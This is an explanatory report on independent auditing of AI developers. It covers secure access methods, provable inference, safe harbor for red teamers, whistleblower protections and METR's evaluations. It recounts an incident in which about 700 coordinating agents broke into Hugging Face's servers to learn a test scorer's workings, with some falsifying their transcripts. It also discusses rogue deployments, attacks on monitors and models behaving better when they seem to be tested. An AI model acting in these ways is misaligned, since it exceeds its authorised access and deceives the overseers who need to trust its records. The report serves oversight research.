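Confidentiality does much less to ease a company's fear of embarrassment than its fear of misuse or copying, because a competent auditor would find the faults. If a company refuses access even to an auditor who works on its premises and is legally bound to secrecy, the risk of misuse or copying explains little of the refusal. The cost of arranging the visit and the fear of what the auditor might find are more likely explanations.

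### How to give access without leaks

The simplest safeguard is a research API. The auditor sends the developer a program that analyses the model, and the developer's servers run it on the real weights and return the results. In the sycophancy example, she could submit a set of conversations and the code for a probe that guesses each user's politics, and get back the probe's accuracy without downloading the activations. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 as a limited example that already existed, since customers could retrain that model without receiving its weights. An auditor would need a much more flexible service.

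Keeping the weights on the server is not always enough to keep them secret, because other numbers can reveal them. Suppose that one layer of a network takes a list of 10,000 activations, x, and multiplies it by a grid of 100 million weights, W, to produce 10,000 new numbers, y:

y = Wx

An auditor who records x and y for 10,000 sufficiently different inputs can write the x lists side by side as a square grid X, and the y lists as a grid Y. Ordinary algebra then recovers every weight in the layer:

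W = YX⁻¹

Exact recovery requires precise records, but the auditor would not need 10,000 prompts, because each token in a long prompt supplies another pair of lists. A few weights, by contrast, would be almost useless to a thief. A simple ban on sharing weights would therefore forbid some harmless requests and allow some dangerous ones. Casper and colleagues suggest letting developers object to particular requests and having someone adjudicate the dispute. In 2024 they considered the design of a flexible and secure API an unsolved research problem.

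Mock models make remote auditing easier. The developer gives the auditor a stand-in for the model and its data, which she can inspect freely. Once her tests work on the stand-in, she submits them to run on the real system. She can correct her mistakes without the developer seeing every attempt, and the developer can read the finished code before running it. But the stand-in may differ from the real model in ways that matter. To investigate a surprising result, she also has to write and submit another test, whereas someone with direct access could look at the model itself.

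An auditor who needs unrestricted white-box access can work in a secure room at the developer's premises, on machines from which she cannot copy files. This takes longer to arrange and requires travel, but she can investigate unexpected results immediately. Nuclear inspection is a precedent. Casper and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, who visit sites with secrets at least as dangerous as a model's weights. 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that Anthropic prefers a comparison with banking, in which supervisors station examiners permanently inside large banks.

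Auditors can remember what they saw in a secure room, so they also need duties of confidentiality. Financial auditors, who see their clients' most sensitive records, receive training in handling confidential information and sign contracts that make them liable for leaks. Each engagement also has terms written for the particular client. In the United States, a public oversight board sets common standards for registered auditors, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires them to be independent, and the securities regulator can punish those who use what they learn for personal gain.

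AI companies and auditors can adopt the same contracts immediately, but they lack the institutions that enforce them. Casper and colleagues doubted whether developers could hold visiting auditors to the rules as firmly as employees without some outside legal structure. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* acknowledged that there were still no standards for what evaluators inside a company should be able to see or how they should report it. A clause that protects trade secrets can also keep an unwelcome finding from the public, and companies and evaluators now argue about what such clauses should cover.

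Casper and colleagues judged that all these safeguards together could reduce the risk of leaks to about that of practices companies already accept. Nobody has measured this, and a single leak of a frontier model's weights would be very damaging. But developers already trust many of their own employees with the same secrets, so the risk from a few supervised visitors is unlikely to be much greater.

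### Proving which model gave an answer

An auditor can examine only the model the developer gives her, no matter how much access she has to it. The company might later serve customers a different version, either to save money or because its engineers kept improving the model. Customers could not easily tell from the replies that the model had changed.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a way to check a model's calculations without revealing its weights. The company built a prototype called FlashProve with researchers at the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. FlashProve uses a zkSNARK, a short cryptographic proof that shows someone performed a calculation correctly but reveals nothing about the secret numbers used in it.

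The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. When the model later answers a prompt, the developer also produces a proof that the answer came from those weights. Anyone with the fingerprint can check the proof. If an auditor records the fingerprint of the model she tested, a customer can check months later whether his answers come from the same weights.

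Anthropic tested its FlashProve prototype on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the commitment takes about 39 minutes to compute and then covers some 16 million requests. One high-end chip can prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is nearly 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds.

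That is a large improvement on the only earlier proof for the same model, which took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). But proving an answer still takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as producing it, so companies are unlikely to prove every reply.

An auditor may not need a proof for every reply. By the 3/n rule, if 300 randomly chosen replies all come with valid proofs, she can be 95% confident that the developer substituted another model in no more than about 1% of cases. At 110 tokens a second, one chip could prove 300 requests of 1,024 tokens in about 47 minutes. This check works only if the developer can't predict which replies she will choose, since it could otherwise use the right model for those alone.

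A valid proof shows only that particular weights produced a particular reply. It does not show whether the model is dangerous, what data the developer trained it on, or whether anyone tested it properly. Nor does it cover the filters around the model, unless the developer commits to those as well. A company can also prove every answer from its public model while keeping a more capable one in-house. Provable inference therefore cannot replace a good audit, but it makes one more useful by showing that the model people use is the one that was audited.

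Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress". The team wrote machine-checked proofs of the system's main guarantees in the formal language Lean, but Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The program that produces the system's proofs has not been formally verified. It handles the developer's secret weights, so an error in it could expose them even if no false proof passed the check. The test on Maverick put no secret at risk, since Meta had already published the weights.

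## How accountability scholars and safety researchers came to ask for the same things

By 2024 many safety researchers wanted developers to let outside auditors examine their models, as accountability scholars had wanted for years. The two groups had not been allies. When an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development in March 2023, critics argued, according to Time, that talk of an apocalypse distracted from harms that AI companies were already causing. That May, after AI company heads and researchers signed a statement warning that AI could cause human extinction, Fortune (2023) quoted the computational linguist Emily Bender, who similarly thought people should worry about the real harms that corporations were doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet". But although the two groups studied different harms, both had been hindered because the companies held most of the evidence.

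### What outside auditors lacked in 2022

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, described this obstacle from the accountability side. Journalists, academics and campaigners had uncovered some of the worst cases of algorithmic bias, yet most proposed laws relied on audits that companies would commission, pay for and control. The US standards agency NIST had overlooked for years that face recognition was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men, because its regular tests did not measure differences between demographic groups. It began measuring them only after outsiders published an audit of the technology called Gender Shades.

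The four authors, from Berkeley and Stanford, compared 13 audit systems in other fields, including nursing homes, organic food and company accounts. In every one, auditors could see some confidential information. A nursing home inspector, for example, can enter the building, read clinical records and interview people. Outside auditors of AI had no such right, which the authors called the "most significant vulnerability" of AI auditing. Some had received legal threats. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying how it delivered advertisements, and the face recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups.

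Even an invited auditor might see little. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit from ORCAA, the consultancy that Cathy O'Neil founded. The audit covered HireVue's documentation of a single assessment and included no independent evaluation of its data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

Auditors need independence as well as access. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the firm under audit did. Car owners who can choose their own inspector tend to choose a lenient one. In a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before. Raji and colleagues concluded that an audit may be no better than a company's audit of itself if the company chooses and pays the auditor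 and decides what the auditor may see.

They proposed an oversight board for AI auditors, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. The board would vet auditors, set standards and perhaps require companies to change auditors periodically. They also wanted legal protection for auditors, a register of audit results and a national system for people to report harm. A similar US database, of suspected vaccine side effects, has helped predict real safety problems. But such reports can also mislead, because some groups report less than others. Residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods, for example, are less likely to complain about the state of their streets, so a regulator that simply counted complaints would neglect them.

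They drew their evidence from other industries and acknowledged that it was selective. They did not discuss models that might deceive their developers or help someone build a weapon. The article's clearest effect was on later proposals. When Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in 2024, they cited its list of five weak points in algorithmic audits: scope, independence, access, professional standards and disclosure.

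### A safe harbor for uninvited testers

Invited auditors negotiate their access, but most people who test a public chatbot open an account and accept the terms of service. In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that those terms prohibited much of the work. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws, and the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney all banned common ways of doing it, such as jailbreaking. A company could close a researcher's account without giving a reason, or sue the researcher.

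The 23 authors knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended one of the authors, the artist Reid Southen, who had shown that its image generator had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem". The company warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Researchers also had reason to fear legal action, because OpenAI had tried to have part of a *New York Times* copyright lawsuit dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

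A safe harbor is a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" asked companies for two, one legal and one technical. Under the legal one, a company would not sue good-faith researchers under American anti-hacking law or the copyright law against bypassing technical locks. Under the technical one, it would try not to close their accounts, and would offer an appeal if it did. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

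The most important condition was that the company should not be the only judge of good faith. Meta and Anthropic had both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this in their existing policies, which covered only conventional security research. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers instead. Colleagues had told them that knowing someone at OpenAI seemed to help people get into its access programmes, while researchers without connections might get no answer.

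The proposal was modest in other ways. It applied only to models that companies had already released, so it would not help anyone test a model kept in-house, and it offered no access to weights or training data. A company's promise also could not protect anyone from criminal law, which matters to researchers who test whether an image generator will produce illegal pictures. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues called the two protections a minimum in *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, the post that launched an accompanying open letter.

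More than 350 researchers and advocates signed the letter, according to Stanford HAI. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA) supported it partly because it agreed with the Algorithmic Justice League, the group behind Gender Shades, that even voluntary policies could teach organisations how to turn reports of harm into repairs.

OpenAI saw an early draft and, before publication, extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the authors thought its scope was still ambiguous. Cohere already permitted stress tests of its API but made no explicit legal promise. Few other companies followed quickly. In July 2023, leading AI companies had promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year later, the Federation of American Scientists found that few had done so.

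### Employees and the right to warn

Employees know what their company has found internally, so they could report things that outside testers miss. In May 2024 the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed how OpenAI discouraged former employees from talking. In her account, which Futurism quotes, the exit agreement barred them from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the company shares they had already earned.

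Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the value of the shares he risked at nearly $2 million. According to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that the company had never enforced the provision and that he had not known about it.

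On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from the ban on criticizing the company (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024). The statement that Quartz published made an exception for agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee.

Twelve days later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies for four commitments:

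- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no financial retaliation for it
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- freedom to raise concerns publicly, as long as trade secrets stay protected
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

The signatories argued that existing whistleblower laws were insufficient because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, and four of those six still worked at OpenAI.

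OpenAI had withdrawn its equity threat before the letter appeared, so press coverage and Kokotajlo's refusal contributed more to that change than the letter did. The letter's wider demands took longer to have any effect. Some states have since passed laws, but in August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve proposals it had not yet enacted. They also explained why retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies, and outsiders have little way to find out who is right.

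A dispute in October 2026 exposed a gap in the 2024 demands. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that, according to Korbak, the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate a serious incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the three researchers accused the company of using pretexts to punish them for being outspoken or working with outsiders. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

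A company that lets its employees criticise it can still punish them for sharing confidential material. The 2024 signatories accepted that companies may protect trade secrets, but their four commitments did not specify who should decide whether an employee had disclosed too much. If the company decides, employees may avoid even permitted conversations with an evaluator, but companies will have a good reason to keep evaluators out if nobody enforces confidentiality.

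### Six demands and the reasons for them

None of these documents contains every demand, but together they cover six, and each demand appeals to both groups for different reasons.

| Demand | Accountability reason | Safety reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | People cannot challenge a decision if they do not know that an algorithm made it | Companies know more about their models' abilities and safeguards than governments or the public do |
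| Researcher access | Outsiders have found discrimination that companies and regulators missed | A model's answers may not expose rare failures, hidden abilities or hidden aims |
| Legal protection for testers | Companies have threatened people who studied their advertising or use of copyrighted work | Criminals ignore terms of service, so banning honest tests leaves more flaws for criminals to exploit |
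| Independent audits | Auditors whom a company chooses and pays tend to be lenient | Companies have a financial motive to accept weak evidence that a model is safe |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees may know about bias that managers would rather keep quiet | Employees see new risks first, often before any law covers them |
| Incident reporting | Complaints direct auditors to systems that are hurting people | A small failure can give warning of a catastrophic one |

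Accountability scholars had also had trouble with employers. Raji and colleagues argued against relying on internal audits, citing Google's dismissal of researchers who had criticised large language models and reports that Facebook had suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. The employees who signed the 2024 letter drew a similar lesson from their own companies.

The demands also depend on one another. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving her none, and that she mainly needs access to people. Pasquale had also complained about businesses that bury investigators in documents. But interviews will help only if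 employees can answer candidly without losing their jobs, so an audit may need whistleblower protection as much as access to the weights.

Accountability scholars and safety researchers both ask for incident reporting, but they mean different schemes. Raji and colleagues wanted members of the public to report harm, which suits a system that rejects tenants or job applicants. But the public would not know that a model had broken out of its test environment, so safety researchers need reports from the company or its employees.

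In September 2026, after identifying six new incidents, OpenAI proposed a voluntary system of this kind, in which outside auditors would review the more complex cases (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Henry Papadatos, who directs the safety organisation SaferAI, welcomed the companies' efforts but thought relying on their goodwill was not enough. A company's reports would also miss harms that it had not noticed or did not consider incidents, such as a biased answer that led to someone losing a job.

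### Agreement about who should judge

The two groups could be asking for the same things while wanting different results. The 2024 documents covered so many risks that someone who cared about only one could still sign. The employees' letter listed risks ranging from entrenched inequality to human extinction. Longpre and colleagues listed bias, hate speech, copyright infringement, fraud and the acquisition of weapons, among others.

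The difference matters when a company meets a demand in a way that serves only one group. If a developer let evaluators inspect a model's internals and search for hidden aims but kept its training data secret, safety researchers would benefit greatly, but an artist who suspected that the model had learned from her pictures would not. If the developer instead published its chatbot's training data and records of how the chatbot treats different groups of users, the artist could search the data and a civil rights lawyer could study the records, but neither the public nor safety researchers would learn about a more capable model that the company used only internally.

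A company could use one kind of audit to deflect attention from another kind of harm. Clearview AI advertised that its face recognition was "100% accurate across all demographic groups" according to a civil liberties group's testing method. Raji and colleagues pointed out that this claim did not address the lawsuits over where the company had obtained people's photographs. They also noted that critics had faulted Twitter, Facebook and HireVue for concentrating on measures of fairness while drawing attention away from privacy, misinformation and whether their products worked. A frontier developer could similarly publish thorough tests for bioweapons knowledge while refusing to answer questions about copyright.

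So the two groups agree mostly about means, but they also share the principle that a company should not be the final judge of its own product. Longpre and colleagues quoted a statement by the Ada Lovelace Institute and a dozen other civil society groups that companies cannot "assign and mark their own homework". The employees' letter made the same argument from inside the industry, since its signatories did not think companies' own governance arrangements could overcome their financial incentives. People who hold this principle can support the same audit law while disagreeing about whether auditors should first look for discrimination or for deception.

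### Who should see the evidence

Accountability scholars and safety researchers overlap in their views on what should be public and what only vetted experts should see. On the accountability side, Raji and colleagues thought auditors could work through a controlled interface, as they do when NIST tests face recognition, and that a register could release audit results only in summary, or only to approved readers. The employees who signed the 2024 letter accepted that, once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should use it before going to the public. Papadatos, the director of a safety organisation, stressed public transparency about incidents.

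Accountability scholars and safety researchers differ more over how many people should get access. Raji and colleagues objected to European rules that gave access only to academics, because academics may choose questions for their novelty and neglect the problems that affected communities care about. They wanted journalists, law firms and public-interest groups to qualify as well. Safety researchers who fear leaks have a reason to admit fewer people, particularly to model weights. But most questions about discrimination or copyright don't require weights, so a developer could let many people see its data while giving only a few access to its weights.

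Safety research gives a reason to use a wider range of testers. Krywko describes an experiment by the nonprofit lab Transluce, which gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. Evaluators who appear to be company staff might therefore see better behaviour than the public does.

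In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Krywko found that Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, and Chiodo, a researcher on existential risk, had nearly the same objection. Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo predicted that auditors who went for drinks with the staff would find it hard to criticise them. Raji and colleagues cited supplier audits that support this concern, but also evidence that auditors who are familiar with a company understand it better, so changing them often would lose some expertise.

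None of the six demands requires a company to publish its weights. People disagree about whether companies should, but the two sides are not accountability scholars and safety researchers. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes the two companies warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, while researchers, startups and advocates of open models defend broad access. Closed developers would benefit commercially from stricter scrutiny of open ones.

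Longpre and colleagues found that researchers liked Meta's open-weight Llama models because they could attack a copy on their own computers without fear of losing an account. The Llama 2 licence left them free to test the model's safety, but it withdrew permission from anyone who used the model's outputs in an intellectual property lawsuit, such as an artist presenting evidence of copying.

### Whether METR and similar groups are independent

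By late 2026, who counted as an independent evaluator had become a political question. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing safety evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. Critics also objected to the evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long supported research on catastrophic risks from AI.

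METR received particular attention because it investigated an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, and a spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials also say that the field has always been small and that people from the leading developers are well suited to evaluating models.

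Raji and colleagues' evidence supports a mixed assessment of METR. It does well on payment, which mattered in the trial of environmental auditors, but less well on selection, since OpenAI chose it for the investigation. Rules for financial auditors also prohibit close relationships with clients. An oversight board could similarly require AI evaluators to disclose family ties, withdraw from some cases and wait before moving between jobs at a developer and an evaluator.

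Effective altruism is a different kind of tie between evaluators and AI companies. An evaluator who believes that AI might cause a catastrophe has no obvious reason to approve a dangerous model, and might be too ready to condemn a safe one. The belief could still bias them towards a company whose leaders share it. From the perspective of accountability scholars, it might also influence which questions evaluators think are worth asking.

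The alternatives have conflicts of interest too. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. Raji and colleagues cite research finding that financial auditors did poorer work when their clients seemed willing to buy other services from them, and that garages with more to sell were more likely to pass cars that did not meet emissions standards. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, but a rival would have a motive to find fault and could learn trade secrets.

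If a public board chose evaluators and a common fund paid them, companies could no longer pick lenient ones. The board would still have to decide which harms the evaluators should examine. A team that searched thoroughly for hidden aims but never checked for discrimination could leave most of the accountability scholars' questions unanswered, even if it were entirely independent of the developer.

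## From test queries to evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators had little access to the first frontier models they tested. METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, examined GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023 to see whether the model could survive and spread on its own, for instance by copying itself to new servers and earning money to pay for them. ARC Evals found the model ineffective at these tasks. OpenAI had given it early access to several versions, but it could not fine-tune them and never tested the version that the public received. The GPT-4 Technical Report acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require testing the final version and fine-tuning by the evaluators.

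ARC Evals became METR in December 2023. METR later said that nobody should think it had audited GPT-4 or Claude. It described its tests as informal pilots done under nondisclosure agreements, and said it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. METR's staff admitted that they could not test every company's models at short notice, but thought the companies' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle.

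### Confidential documents

Over the next few years, most outside testing still took place shortly before a release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as tests that confirm a developer's safety claims or add evidence for them. Some evaluators had no access before release, some had less than a week, and others had more than 20 working days. Evaluators with several weeks can design tests for a particular model and repeat the ones that go wrong, while those with only a few days mostly have to run the tests they already have.

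Anthropic then began to share confidential documents. In October 2025, METR published a review of a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. METR read the unredacted version and said it had more access than in any previous evaluation it had done. For a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again received an unredacted version and other material, and later a revised version that Anthropic had not yet published. METR could therefore check whether the redacted passages supported the reports' conclusions, which readers of the public versions have to take on trust.

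In March 2026, METR also reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. The employee found several new vulnerabilities. Querying Claude would not have exposed them, however many queries were sent, because the faults were in the company's safeguards, not in the model.

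### Internal models at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered models that the public could not use. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. They also supplied non-public information about the models' capabilities, how they used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress.

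METR investigated whether the companies' internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Testing a model provides evidence about means and perhaps about motive, but opportunity depends on the company's security and monitoring, which outsiders mostly learn about from the company itself. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments at the time, but could not have made them highly robust against security measures. It expected the potential robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

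METR assessed each company's internal use of AI rather than a single model before its release, and designed the exercise so that evaluators could repeat it periodically, whether or not a release was due. This suits the risk better than pre-release testing, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or may never release it. METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

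Participation was voluntary, and any company could leave silently before it approved the use of its confidential information. If another company had joined, disliked what METR was finding and left, readers would not have known. Companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason to leave, so a report produced on these terms may give too favourable a picture of the industry. METR acknowledged that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. It offered the silent exit partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

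The companies did not always give this much access. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API before its release. OpenAI provided the final version of the model, a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails, the raw chain of thought, a setup guide for its coding software and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. ARC Evals had received much less in 2023. But METR did not list fine-tuning as part of its access, so its access to the model was still black-box, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

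### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to analyse the incident. Fortune (2026) reports that their 91-page analysis came out on the same day in August as OpenAI's own 37-page account.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. METR took no payment, but OpenAI let the investigators use about $400,000 worth of its models' time to analyse the data. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned, and whether they collaborated or concealed their actions. OpenAI chose the period to be examined, from 26 June to 13 July,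 though nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later.

The original plan was a single two-day visit. For that visit and the next, the investigators had about 285 transcripts of agents at work. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they were a poor guide to how many agents stayed out of the attack. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used one shared message board, including some the investigators already had. In all, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

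From this evidence they worked out that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on the board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents were taking a test of hacking skills, and many had tasks that were impossible by accident. Their chains of thought suggest that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, and show that some recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Hugging Face's own records could show the break-in but not this reasoning.

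The extra visits also let the investigators correct a mistake. They had assumed that a label in the agents' messages meant a project phase, but on the third visit they learned that it was a name, usually that of an agent that had done much of the organising.

Some of the remaining difficulties had nothing to do with secrecy, and OpenAI could not have solved them by sharing more files. Most transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of the record.

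Other gaps came from the terms of access. In July, METR had described what a thorough investigation of such an incident would need, and The Decoder summarised its requirements. The table compares those requirements with what the investigators had.

| What METR says an investigation needs | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either |
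| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because training was out of scope |
| For more depth, experiments that remove parts of the training data | None |

Without access to the main model, the investigators could not test whether its agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also could not find out how the behaviour had arisen, because they did not have the training data. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unsanctioned message boards during training in May and continued to compromise the company's own systems after 13 July, but the investigation did not cover either of these.

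### Why testing the final model is not enough

Apollo Research used the incident to argue that outsiders need access throughout a model's development. Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a model shortly before its public release, using the final checkpoint, which is the version saved at the end of training. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is inadequate.

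Some of the most severe risks may arise when a company uses a model internally, often long before release. A model that helps with the company's research might start a rogue deployment or tamper with its successor, and a test of the final version would come too late. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. For example, an evaluator needs to know whether monitoring covers every internal use and how staff respond to a warning, and cannot learn this by questioning the model. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, also makes good behaviour in a final test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

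METR had made a similar case in January 2025, and OpenAI later supplied evidence for it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that existing pre-release tests had not detected, and OpenAI suspended access to the model. It then used what it had learned to write new tests and add monitoring. An outside evaluator who had run only the old tests would presumably have missed the failures too.

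But OpenAI found those failures without outside help, so the example does not show that outsiders are necessary. Apollo Research argues that an independent reviewer can examine the sensitive details of a training run and report only a conclusion, which makes the developer's claims more credible without revealing its secrets. Apollo concedes that developers know their own training runs far better than any outsider could. But it thinks that understanding how models come to scheme, or covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, takes different skills from building models. A specialist organisation could develop those skills once and use them at several companies, provided outside review became normal practice.

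Apollo is right that a test of the final model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened while OpenAI was testing an internal model. It is less clear that embedded evaluators would have caught it. According to Fortune, OpenAI itself did not know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, and its staff had far more access than any visiting evaluator. If evaluators had noticed the message boards during training in May, they would have had about two months to raise the alarm. But to notice them, they would have needed to know where to look or have tools that searched for such behaviour automatically.

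### The promises of September 2026

In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in every frontier company, with "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). They would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trained them. Anthropic committed to this immediately, regardless of what its competitors did. On 12 September, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

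Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is much weaker because, as worded there, a company could comply by letting an outside group test each new model through an API, as OpenAI had done with METR in June.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the stronger promises but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on companies' decisions. Gyges was more hostile, arguing that METR had too few staff to check Anthropic and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR had announced about $71 million in new funding commitments in August, which should help with staffing, but the money does not stop Anthropic from revoking METR's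 authority. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is weakest here, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

### What the companies delivered

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and have nearly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

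METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

OpenAI announced the first phase of its programme on 16 November, with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms at length. OpenAI says assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on the evaluation. These include model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, and discussions with the staff responsible.

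Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims that Apollo had set out in October, in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), as claims any developer must be able to make:

- training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' control
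- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour
- the model has never attempted it during internal use
- the developer would detect the reasoning behind it

To check these claims, Apollo will first get selected unreleased models, relevant training data, records of changes to training, and behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged.

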